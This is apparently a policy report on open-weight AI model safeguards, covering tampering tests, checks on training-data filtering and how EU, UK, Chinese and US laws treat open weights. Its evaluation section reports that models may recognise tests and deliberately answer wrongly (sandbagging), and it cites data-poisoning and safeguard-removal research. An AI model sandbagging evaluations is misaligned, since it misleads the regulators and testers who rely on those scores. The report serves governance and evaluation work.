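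In October 2025, Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of that year's most downloaded families of open-weight language models. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report on tampering tests. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing the results.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose two developers want to release open-weight models. One filtered dangerous biology out of model A's training data, while the other left it in and trained model B to refuse questions about it. A tester gives both models the same 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the tester counts a refusal as a guess. The tester then spends the same budget tampering with each model, and tests the altered version of A again with scientific papers supplied. All the figures below are invented.

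| Model | As released | After tampering | After tampering, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (filtered data) | 27% | 31% | 50% |
| B (refusal training) | 28% | 58% | Not tested |
| Best existing open model | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |

Guessing narrows the gaps between these scores. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest, its score is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*), so *k* = (score − 0.25) / 0.75. On this estimate, A can answer 3% of the questions as released, 8% after tampering and 33% with documents. B goes from 4% to 44%, and the existing model can answer 40%.

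With 400 questions, a difference of less than about six or seven points between two scores could easily be luck. A's rise from 27% to 31% and B's three-point lead over the existing model might both be luck, but B's 30-point rise is far too large to be.

As released, A and B look equally safe, so a regulator who saw only these scores could not tell which safeguard was stronger.

**B after tampering.** B's safeguard fails against an attacker with this budget. One successful attack proves this, even without a twin for comparison. But the result doesn't show that releasing B would add much risk, because people can already download a model that does about as well. The tester also hasn't tampered with that existing model. If tampering raised its score to 62%, an attacker would gain nothing new from B on this test.

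Model A's safeguard withstood this tampering attack. To tell whether the filter was responsible, the tester needs to run the same attack on an otherwise identical model without the filter. If the attack raised that model's score to 57%, the attack works and the filter probably made the difference. If the score reached only 33%, the attack may have been poor, or the model may be too weak to learn the subject. Even with a good comparison model, the result wouldn't show how well A would withstand an attack with twice the budget.

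A's score jumps to 50% when it is given the right papers, which shows that the filter protects much less against an attacker who has them. This is less worrying if the papers state the answers outright, because the test then mostly measures reading. Comparing A's 50% with the existing model's 55% also isn't fair, since only A had the papers. If the existing model scored 80% with them, an attacker would still have good reason to prefer it to A.

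Both releases therefore seem to add little risk on this test, but for different reasons. A without documents is much less useful to an attacker than what is already available, while B is about equally useful. If B had come out before the existing model, the same test would have shown a large increase in risk, so a low marginal risk is no evidence that B's safeguard works. A's safeguard is better, but it doesn't protect anyone from the model that is already public.

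### From test scores to real harm

All of these scores come from proxy tasks meant to stand in for a real attack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written questions may not predict success in a laboratory. The questions, or very similar ones, may also have been in the model's training data. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and think publishing one could be a security risk.

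Testers can make their tests more realistic. For the test with unpublished procedures, OpenAI asked scientists to write down laboratory work they had done themselves, and used 52 procedures that weren't available online. Testers can also run "uplift" trials, which compare people who have a model with people who don't. Zhang describes one from March 2026 in which novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate as novices with only an internet search. The trial measured how much the models helped people answer questions about biology, but not how much they helped with laboratory work.

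Low scores on proxy tests are often easier to interpret than high ones. Wallace and colleagues argue that a model that does well on hacking tests may still lack something an attacker needs, while one that does badly is clearly missing important skills. A low score supports that conclusion only if the model makes a full attempt at the tasks.

Tse and colleagues report that advanced models increasingly tell tests apart from real use. A model that recognised a test of dangerous knowledge might give wrong answers on purpose, and its developer might then publish it as safe. Tampering helps because fine-tuning rewards the model for answering correctly. Testers can also use software from Dombrowski and colleagues, which reads the probability that the model gives to each option and takes the highest as its answer, even where the model would have refused. In the invented example, this method might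 have revealed most of B's knowledge before any tampering. It would be less reliable against a model that deliberately favoured wrong options, so testers should give less weight to a low score when the model shows signs of recognising the test.

### Who should test, and what they should publish

The developer has the weights first and knows the model best, so it should make its own serious attempt to break the safeguard. But it also has an incentive not to try very hard, because it wants the safeguard to pass. OpenAI partly addressed this by asking the evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. They read a draft, received unpublished details and had a one-hour session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. As a result, OpenAI added training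 data on laboratory procedures and tried stronger tools for the model.

That review improved the study, but OpenAI still carried out the tampering itself. The study would be more convincing if an independent team then received the weights, its own budget and the freedom to choose its attacks. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI are an obvious choice for biology tests, where the most realistic questions are too sensitive to share widely. Zhang suggests that an outside body could also check whether companies tested against the attackers they described, much as auditors check a factory's quality controls.

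An independent team would need to start testing well before the planned release, because it can't complete a seven-figure attack on a very large model in the eleven days between Kimi K3's launch and the deadline for publishing its weights. Tse and colleagues add that developers should repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the training methods or the tools a model can use.

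Testers who publish their results in full could help attackers, but if they publish too little, nobody else can check the results. Wallace and colleagues described their methods in general terms and kept the altered weights private. Dombrowski and colleagues published more than a thousand dangerous questions without the answers. OpenAI keeps some of its biology questions secret, which also stops other developers from training on them.

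Developers could publish the attacker profile, the budget, the kinds of attack, and the overall scores with their margins of error. They should include the attacks that succeeded, since a report that lists only failed attacks would make any safeguard look good. They could share the questions, answers, training documents and exact settings with only the regulator and approved testers. After testing, the testers will have a copy of the model that has no safeguards and has had extra training in causing harm. They should guard this copy as carefully as the developer guards its unreleased models, and delete it when they no longer need it.

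## How could a regulator check what a developer says about its training data?

A regulator can check a developer's claim about data filtering fairly well if the developer cooperates and has kept the right records, but hardly at all otherwise. The published weights don't show which documents the developer removed, so the regulator needs the filter, the data and the training logs. Even complete records can't show how much hazardous material the model learned, because an honest developer's filter still misses some hazardous text and nobody can yet predict how much a model will learn from it.

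### What developers disclose

Most public claims about filtering are too vague to check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developer removed duplicates, unnecessary personal data and sexual content before training. The developer calls this "pretraining data filtering for harmful content", but the categories it names don't include weapons or hacking, and it leaves filters for individual harms to the future. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had published by 2025. Several mentioned filtering out harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

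A regulator could start by asking for the filter's code, but it would also need the settings, such as the score at which the filter removes a document. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier removed 4.96% of documents in the final phase of training with a cut-off of about 0.01, and 2.02% with a cut-off of 0.5.

A developer's code and settings show what filter it could have run, but not whether it ran the filter on all its data or left the flagged documents out of training. *ExclaveFL* (2024) notes that people usually have to accept such claims based on the developer's reputation.

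### Measuring a filter's mistakes

A filter can miss hazardous text, or it can remove harmless text, which is called a false positive. The filter's recall is the share of hazardous text that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed text that is hazardous.

The word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents in testing (its recall). The share of flagged documents that were hazardous (its precision) was 58% on a test set based mainly on scientific papers, and 44% once the team added web pages. These figures depend heavily on the test set. About a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than on the ordinary web, where precision would be much lower. The hazardous examples also came almost entirely from scientific papers. The team had an AI model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles to add variety, but a filter could still do well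 on this test and miss hazardous forum posts.

Regulators could also ask for samples of the removed text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an audit of 975 documents that a safety classifier had rated severely harmful. Only 2.7% turned out to be severe, and 61% were benign, including source code and safety data sheets for chemicals. The audit covered only text the classifier had flagged, so it could not measure how much harmful text the classifier had missed. Measuring that requires samples of the text the developer kept.

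### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens of text, of which 1.5 billion (0.01%) are hazardous. The table compares two filters. All figures are invented.

| | Moderate filter | Aggressive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text caught (recall) | 95% | 99% |
| Harmless text wrongly removed | 1% | 5% |
| Hazardous tokens left in | 75 million | 15 million |
| Harmless tokens lost | 150 billion | 750 billion |

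The moderate filter removes about 105 harmless tokens for each hazardous one it catches, because harmless text is much more common. This loses only 1% of the data, but the false positives will cluster in neighbouring subjects. If biology made up 2% of the text and all the false positives came from it, the model would lose half its biology. The *Deep Ignorance* word list includes "coronaviruses", "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", and the strong version of the filter deleted any document with two listed terms. A similar list for hacking would probably catch much of the advice that defenders need. False positives do more damage if the developer also trains the model to be worse at the removed text, as Glarou and Jaggi did, because the model then unlearns useful material as well as missing it.

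Random sampling would be a poor way to check whether a developer had run the moderate filter. Suppose all documents are the same length, and reviewers read 10,000 of those the developer kept. If the developer ran the filter, only about one kept document in 200,000 is hazardous, so the reviewers would probably find none. But if the developer never ran it, one document in 10,000 is hazardous, and the reviewers would still find none 37% of the time.

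Reviewers would learn more from documents that scored just below the filter's cut-off, or from sources such as virology journals. They could also add known hazardous documents to a copy of the data and count how many the filter catches. If they added 500 and the filter caught 95% of them, they could estimate its recall to within about two percentage points, though only for the kinds of document they added.

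### Are 75 million tokens enough to learn from?

Seventy-five million tokens would fill several hundred books. Whether a model would learn anything dangerous from that text depends on what it contains, how often it repeats the same facts and how large the model is.

Experiments differ widely on how much text it takes to restore filtered knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, a filtered model with a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and these models needed 85 to 92 million tokens to close the equivalent gap. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models still lagged behind unfiltered ones after 305 million tokens. These experiments used different subjects, models and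 tests, so they don't establish a safe amount. They also trained the models on the missing text in one concentrated stretch, whereas the leftover text in the example would be scattered throughout the training run.

A model can learn almost nothing from a set of documents if they make up too small a share of its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters remembered almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mixture, but got 80% of the facts right at 40%. A smaller model learned almost nothing from a 20% share even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. They attribute this to limited capacity, which a model uses for whatever most improves its predictions overall.

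In the worked example, hazardous text makes up just 0.0005% of what remains, but that may not be low enough for today's leading models. The threshold fell as models grew, and the largest model that Gu and colleagues tested had 6.9 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the leading ones. The biographies they used also contained a huge number of unrelated facts, while hazardous documents may repeat the same few.

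Other research suggests that models can learn from text that is rare in their training data. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text the training data contained. A planted behaviour is much simpler than laboratory knowledge, though, so 250 is not a useful estimate of how many documents would teach a model biology.

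A large model could probably pick up isolated facts from 75 million tokens. It seems less likely to learn a complete procedure, unless the filter missed several good descriptions of that procedure. A regulator therefore can't judge a filter by its recall alone, and a rule requiring 95% or 99% recall would be somewhat arbitrary.

### Inspecting the data and the training logs

The most direct check is to let inspectors search the whole dataset in confidence with their own classifier, perhaps on the developer's computers. They could look for kinds of text that the developer's filter wasn't designed to catch. But they also need to know that the developer trained the model on this dataset and not another one.

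*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check a developer's claims about its training data, called a "Proof-of-Training-Data". Before training, the developer computes a short digital fingerprint of the dataset. The fingerprint determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents, so changing a single document would change both. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, and afterwards gives inspectors the data, code and checkpoints.

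The inspectors can then test each checkpoint on the documents that came immediately before it. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen, so the checkpoint should do unusually well on those documents. If it doesn't, the developer may have faked the checkpoint or skipped some of the data. The inspectors can also repeat a short stretch of training and see whether they get roughly the same weights. The basic checks use about 1.3% of the computing power used for training, and repeating stretches of training adds to that.

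Choi and colleagues tested this on models with up to a billion parameters. When they secretly added computer code equal to 5% of the data in one stretch of training, the weights changed more than they should have, and repeating that stretch exposed the addition. They acknowledge that a developer could still add a modest amount of data in a few places without being detected. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the training data doesn't exist until the model produces it.

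A perfect proof would show that the inspectors have the right data, but they would still have to find the hazardous text in it. The proof would not reveal the 75 million tokens in the example, because they are part of the dataset the developer declared.

Cryptography might let the developer reveal less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) discusses protocols that certify statistical properties of training data without showing any examples. A developer might use one to prove that every document scored below the filter's cut-off, but the proof would not rule out documents that the filter had mistakenly scored too low. Choi and colleagues considered a full cryptographic proof of training impractically slow.

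Without the developer's help, a tester can try membership inference, which estimates from a model's responses whether a particular document was in its training data. This might catch a developer that kept a document it claimed to have removed. Showing that the developer had removed everything it should have would be much harder. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists, as a problem for future research, how to verify that a model was not trained on a given dataset.

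### How removed knowledge can return

A developer can filter its web data well and then reintroduce the knowledge, for example through synthetic data, which is training text written by an AI model. If that model has learned the filtered subject, it may include the missing facts in text that looks quite unlike the documents the filter was built to recognise. Some developers also have a model rewrite their best documents several times. Gu and colleagues found that adding compact rewrites helped models memorise much more, so rewriting a hazardous document that the filter missed could make its contents easier for a model to learn.

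O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately incorrect text about biological threats, hoping to make the real knowledge harder to acquire, but this often raised the models' scores on questions related to biological weapons. The team suspects that exposure to the subject, even through false text, improved the models' guesses.

A model can also gain hazardous knowledge through distillation from a stronger model. Beam's developer used distillation to combine the abilities of two "teacher" models, and trained at least one of them from Beam's own filtered base. A developer that used an unfiltered teacher could pass on the knowledge its filter had removed, without using any hazardous web pages. If the teacher belongs to a rival, the developer may not know what data it was trained on, and may not want to admit to copying it.

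Later fine-tuning is the simplest way for a model to regain what filtering removed. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after about 100,000 tokens, which is less text than a long novel. A regulator can therefore learn little from a claim about pretraining data unless the claim also covers synthetic text, teacher models and every later stage of training. The regulator would need a new statement whenever the developer released an updated version.

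### Secrecy, copyright and foreign developers

Developers treat their choice of data as a trade secret, and rivals could learn a lot from a full list of sources. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated set of computers that both sides trust. The developer would give the regulator only fingerprints of the data and weights, and would load the originals onto those computers for the inspection.

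Copyright may be a bigger obstacle. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for training on their work, and a complete record of the training data could be used as evidence against a developer, so some developers might prefer to keep poor records. Lawmakers could allow inspection records to be used only for safety purposes, but copyright holders would have good reason to object. The public summary of training data that the EU requires avoids some of these problems, but a summary can't show how much a filter missed.

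Publishing the details of a filter could also help attackers. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models, and printed 100 of the 6,178 terms on their word list, but withheld the text they had removed. This seems sensible, because most of the terms are ordinary scientific vocabulary, while the removed documents would give attackers a convenient collection to study. A very accurate classifier deserves similar care, because anyone could use it to search the web for hazardous text. Developers could publish error rates and the share of text removed, and give the remaining details to the regulator.

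None of these checks works well on a developer that refuses to cooperate. This seriously limits American and European regulators, since Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. A regulator can't inspect a dataset in another country without permission, but it can download the weights and test them.

### Can process checks replace tests of the finished model?

Checks on the training process should supplement tests of the finished model. A developer can filter honestly and still release a dangerous model because the filter missed too much, the model regained the knowledge another way, or it worked the knowledge out from harmless text. Casper and colleagues list that last possibility as an open question. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss had no measurable effect. If the records look good but testers can restore a dangerous ability with few resources, the regulator should rely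 on the test results.

Process checks can still improve those tests. If they show that a filter missed documents in certain languages or subjects, testers know where to look first. Testers can also use the removed documents to retrain the model in a worst-case evaluation. Good records also help explain a low score, because they are evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, rather than that it is hiding it or that the testers did a poor job.

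Process checks can also begin before training, when a bad filter is still easy to fix. At that point a regulator could ask for the filter's measured error rates and a fingerprint of the dataset, and require the developer to save its checkpoints and random seeds. Choi and colleagues' method needs few other changes to training, but a developer can't add it afterwards.

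## How do current laws and government programmes treat open-weight releases?

Most current laws treat open-weight models much the same whether or not their safeguards work. They either apply the same rules to open and closed models or loosen the rules for open ones based on their licence. The European Union (EU) comes closest to distinguishing releases with safeguards from those without. Its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent depends partly on whether a system has adequate safeguards, and open-source systems are not exempt. The US government's voluntary review of new models reportedly excludes open-weight models.

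| Law or programme | Are open weights exempt? | Does the treatment depend on safeguards? | Must safeguards survive tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Partly, unless the model poses "systemic risk" | No, it depends on the licence and the model's scale | To an undefined degree, for developers of systemic-risk models who sign a voluntary code |
| EU "nudification" ban | No | Yes, unless the system is meant for making such images | Yes, against changes that aren't technically "significant" |
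| UK offence covering child abuse image generators | No | No, it depends on what the generator is for | No |
| Chinese rules for public AI services | Not by name, but they regulate services | No | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No, developers describe their own precautions |
| US voluntary review | Yes, reportedly | No | No |

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

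The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI systems, which are the products people use, and for the general-purpose models those products are built on. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source developers can be exempt from the documentation requirement, but not from the other two. CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the conditions for this exemption: a free and open-source licence, no monetisation, and public weights, architecture and usage information.

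None of these conditions concerns safety. If two developers published equally dangerous weights, the one with the more permissive licence could have less paperwork, whether or not either had filtered its training data.

A model with "systemic risk" loses this relief. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it adversarially, protect it against theft and misuse, reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Foo, 2025, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, Reuters).

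OpenAI's gpt-oss was probably trained with fewer than the 10^25 calculations above which the EU's systemic-risk duties apply. Training its larger version took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can do about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Even at full speed, the chips would have done about 7.6 × 10^24 calculations in that time. The EU would therefore probably not have required the tampering test that OpenAI ran on the model. A model above the threshold would face all the systemic-risk duties, even if its developer had removed every trace of dangerous biology.

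Computing power is an even worse guide to the harm from image generators. The Commission counts a model that produces text, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. But a small model can make convincing fake nudes. NTIA's *Recommendations*, from the 2024 US review of open weights, notes that many image and video models need no more than 10 billion parameters and that people can make deepfake videos on a personal computer.

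#### The Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they meet the Act's duties. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, given how they release the model. The chapter suggests measures such as filtering training data, training a model to refuse, and not publishing the weights at first.

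This comes close to requiring tamper resistance, but the code doesn't set an attack budget. Suppose a developer shows that its safeguard survives 500 steps of fine-tuning. One official might accept this, while another might object that an attacker could run 10,000 steps for very little money. Under the stricter reading, hardly any safeguard added after pretraining would qualify, so a developer with a dangerous model would have to rely on data filtering or keep the weights private.

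Either official could also cite the reference to release strategy. Weights that anyone can alter seem to need stronger safeguards than a hosted service does. But a developer could argue that the code shouldn't require protections that nobody knows how to build. The first reading fits the Act's purpose better, because the public faces the same danger whether or not a solution exists.

Developers don't have to sign. Meta, then one of the best-known publishers of open weights, refused in July 2025. A developer that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's duties, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

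#### People who modify a model

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, with a provider's duties for the modification only. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which aren't legally binding, this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the threshold applies only to other people's changes, so a model fine-tuned by its original developer still counts as the same model.

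This rule makes sense for a company that fine-tunes a model on its customer service records, but it will almost never apply to someone who removes safeguards. A third of the computing power used to train gpt-oss is 700,000 hours on an H100. The longest attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments took 34 chip-hours, though on a much smaller model, and removing refusals usually takes less effort than restoring filtered knowledge. The person who publishes an "uncensored" copy therefore has no duties as a model provider. The original developer has already met its own duties if its safeguards were robust enough, but it is not yet clear what counts as robust enough.

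#### The training data summary

Every developer of a general-purpose model, including open-source developers, must complete the Commission's template for summarising training data. Developers whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

In the template, developers describe what they did to avoid or remove illegal content, such as images of child sexual abuse. Virology papers and descriptions of hacking techniques are mostly legal, so a developer can complete the template without mentioning whether it filtered them. The summary may help a regulator check a claim about sexual images, but it gives almost no information about the filtering that matters most for biological weapons.

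### Does the nudification ban depend on missing safeguards?

In July 2026 EU lawmakers amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

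An app designed to undress people is illegal whatever safeguards it has. For other systems, the answer does depend on safeguards. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that a developer may not supply such a system if:

- its design, training or features make the banned material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome;
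- users can get that outcome without "significant technical modification"; and
- it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the outcome reliably and to correct misuse.

The Act exempts many open-source AI systems from its other rules, but not from this ban. A developer who adds good safeguards can therefore publish an image generator that would be illegal without them. This is a two-track rule, but it covers only one kind of harm.

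#### What counts as an adequate safeguard?

The regulation's introductory notes, known as recitals, help courts interpret it. Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Since users can leave out filters and abuse detection when they run a downloaded model, an open-weight developer would have to rely mainly on what it did to the training data and the weights.

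Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The word "demonstrably" should help regulators, because a developer can't meet that standard just by announcing that it filtered its data, as Alibaba did in a single sentence about its video generator Wan. A regulator could reasonably ask for test results.

The developer must also plan for foreseeable ways around its safeguards that don't involve significant technical modification. The law doesn't define "significant technical modification", but some cases seem fairly clear. Turning off a separate filter, like the one supplied with the first Stable Diffusion, is a minor change, so a developer that relied on one today would probably break the law. Retraining a well-filtered model on thousands of explicit images is a significant change, and the original developer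 would probably not be responsible if someone else did it.

The most common case lies between these two. Someone does the significant technical work of training a small add-on that restores a model's ability to make explicit images, then posts it on a site such as Civitai. Thousands of others install it in a few clicks. Filtering the training data will probably protect the developer of a popular model if courts count the work of making the add-on, but it may not if they consider only the ordinary user's effort.

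The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final version could settle this. It would be sensible to judge the developer by how hard the first modification was, since that is the part it can influence, and to separately pursue whoever distributes the add-on.

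Open-weight developers also can't correct misuse the way a hosted service can. Recital 12 allows for this by calling only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, and it gives open-source releases as an example. Preventive measures, too, need only be "reasonable for the specific AI system". If regulators interpreted that phrase leniently, the developers with the least control after release would be held to the weakest standard. It would be safer for regulators to expect less correction from these developers but still insist on good preventive measures.

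#### Gaps in the ban

The ban may not cover bare weights. It applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A company that publishes only weights could argue that it has supplied only a model. Regulators could reply that the recital mentions training-time safeguards and open-source releases, which would be odd if lawmakers meant to exclude most open image generators. But open-source releases also include complete apps, so that reply isn't conclusive.

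In October, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommended in *Targeted and Ignored* that the new rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models. They had searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites that host sexual deepfakes or similar material. They linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women. This figure includes old search results and pages that only advertise a nudifier app next to a politician's biography. They found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women.

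Individuals may also fall outside the ban. Under the Act, a developer makes a system available only if it supplies the system, even for free, in the course of a commercial activity. The ban on use doesn't apply to private individuals acting for personal, non-professional reasons. The ban may therefore not cover a hobbyist who shares a pornographic add-on or a student who uses it on a classmate's photograph, though both may be committing crimes under national law. The ban will mainly affect companies, which is useful, but individuals do much of the modification that Kamachee and colleagues describe.

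### The United Kingdom

The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence covers hobbyists whom the EU ban may miss, such as someone who fine-tunes an ordinary model for this purpose or knowingly keeps a copy of the resulting model.

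The offence places no duty on the developer of the original model. A company that publishes a general image generator with no safeguards hasn't made it for child abuse, even if it can easily foresee that people will adapt it for that purpose. The UK offence, which punishes the people who adapt models, therefore complements the EU rules, which require companies to make abuse harder, and a government could adopt both.

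In November 2025 the UK government also proposed an amendment that allows it to authorise AI companies and child protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can create images of child sexual abuse. Creating such an image is otherwise a crime even if the person only wants to test a model, so developers have had to guess how well their safeguards work. EU lawmakers dealt with the same problem in recital 13, which says that the ban shouldn't prevent testing where national law permits it.

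Authorised testing matters especially for open weights, because a tester who can't legally produce the banned images can't fully measure what a model does after tampering. But neither country's approach requires such a test before someone publishes an image generator.

The UK relies on AISI to address the risks of hacking and biological weapons. AISI's tests of open-weight models can inform other governments and companies, but they don't give it the power to prevent a model's release.

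### China

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, but China's main rules on generative AI regulate services. The interim measures of 2023 apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a chatbot there must follow them, whether or not it also publishes the weights. The measures weren't designed to cover publishing weights for people elsewhere to download.

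China has a standard for filtering training data. In 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, told providers of public AI services not to collect data from a source if more than 5% of it was illegal or harmful. The committee's list of risks mostly covers political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights, so a developer could follow the standard carefully and still train on detailed virology.

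According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 also recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose the risks of open-source models, define prohibited uses and clarify security obligations. These steps would be useful, but someone planning an attack can ignore a list of prohibited uses.

The voluntary framework by Tse and colleagues goes much further, and one of China's main developers helped write it. It divides releases into three zones:

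- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights if the risk stays broadly acceptable even for maliciously altered versions.
- **Yellow:** the developer adds precautions and restricts or stages the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access first.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

An open-weight model that outperforms the best closed models should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well behind them needs only light checks.

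The green zone sets a demanding standard, because the developer has to judge the altered model as well as the one it publishes. A developer could meet it with a durable safeguard or with a model that was never very capable. But developers classify their own models, and nobody can punish them for choosing the wrong zone. To turn the framework into law, China would mainly have to add an independent evaluator and consequences for ignoring its results.

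### California and New York

US states have gone further than Congress, and their main laws don't distinguish between open and closed weights. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents.

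California's SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that publishes weights has the same duties as one that sells access. But the law doesn't require minimum safeguards. A company could truthfully write that it relies on refusals and does no tampering tests, and readers would mostly have to judge that approach for themselves. The company would break the law if it claimed to do such tests and didn't.

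This transparency could still be useful, because few open-weight developers publish tampering tests. If several large developers had to describe their methods, it would be easier to notice when one had left out such a test. The revenue limit weakens this effect, because a start-up can release a very capable model before it earns $500 million a year.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. As passed by the legislature in June 2025, the bill would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53, including removing that prohibition. Under the original wording, a regulator could have argued that publishing the weights of a dangerous model created an unreasonable risk because users could remove its safeguards in an afternoon.

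An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, dealt with tampering much more directly. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A model that someone fine-tuned for $10 million or less would still have counted as a derivative of the original developer's model. Developers would also have had to explain how their tests accounted for changes made after training.

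The EU's rule for modifiers has nearly the opposite effect from SB 1047's. SB 1047 would have kept the original developer partly responsible for modifications that used little compute, which would have given it a strong reason to make its safeguards hard to remove. Under the EU rule, someone who makes such a modification doesn't become a provider, and the original developer is responsible for it only through its general duty to reduce risks.

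Open-weight developers objected to SB 1047 because they can't control what others do with a model. Legislators accepted part of this argument and limited the bill's "full shutdown" requirement to copies the developer controlled, since nobody could switch off the rest. They kept the duty of care for derivatives, which was reasonable because a developer can consider likely modifications before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

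### Federal policy since 2024

NTIA recommended in 2024 that the US government monitor open weights without restricting them. It found too little evidence on marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out. It worried that a ban would prevent researchers from collecting the evidence needed to decide.

NTIA recommended that officials list specific risks and choose warning signs, thresholds and possible responses for each. If a warning sign passed its threshold, officials would consider acting. The possible responses range from better defences, such as controls on dangerous materials, to licences or limits on publishing weights. NTIA wanted strong evidence before the government used the harshest of these.

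The plan was to treat the capabilities of closed models as an early warning, since open models tend to catch up. NTIA called the time they take to do so the "policymaking runway". Officials have to act during that time because they can't withdraw a capability once an open model that has it is released. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out. That is very little time to gather evidence, agree on a response and consult the public. NTIA also conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. The plan can work now only if officials agree on the thresholds and responses in advance.

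NTIA also recommended that the government decide which models should be tested before anyone publishes their weights. But the testing programme that the White House finalised in August 2026 apparently excludes open-weight models. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, companies can voluntarily let the government evaluate a new model's hacking abilities before release, but only if the model is closed and "state of the art". The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, so these details come from people familiar with it.

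Tech Brew suggests two reasons for leaving out open weights. One is that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so reviewing them would be rather pointless. The other, which it considers more likely, is that the administration wants American companies to publish more open models and compete with Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said the administration is "extremely interested" in ways to build US open-source AI.

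### Should the federal review include open weights?

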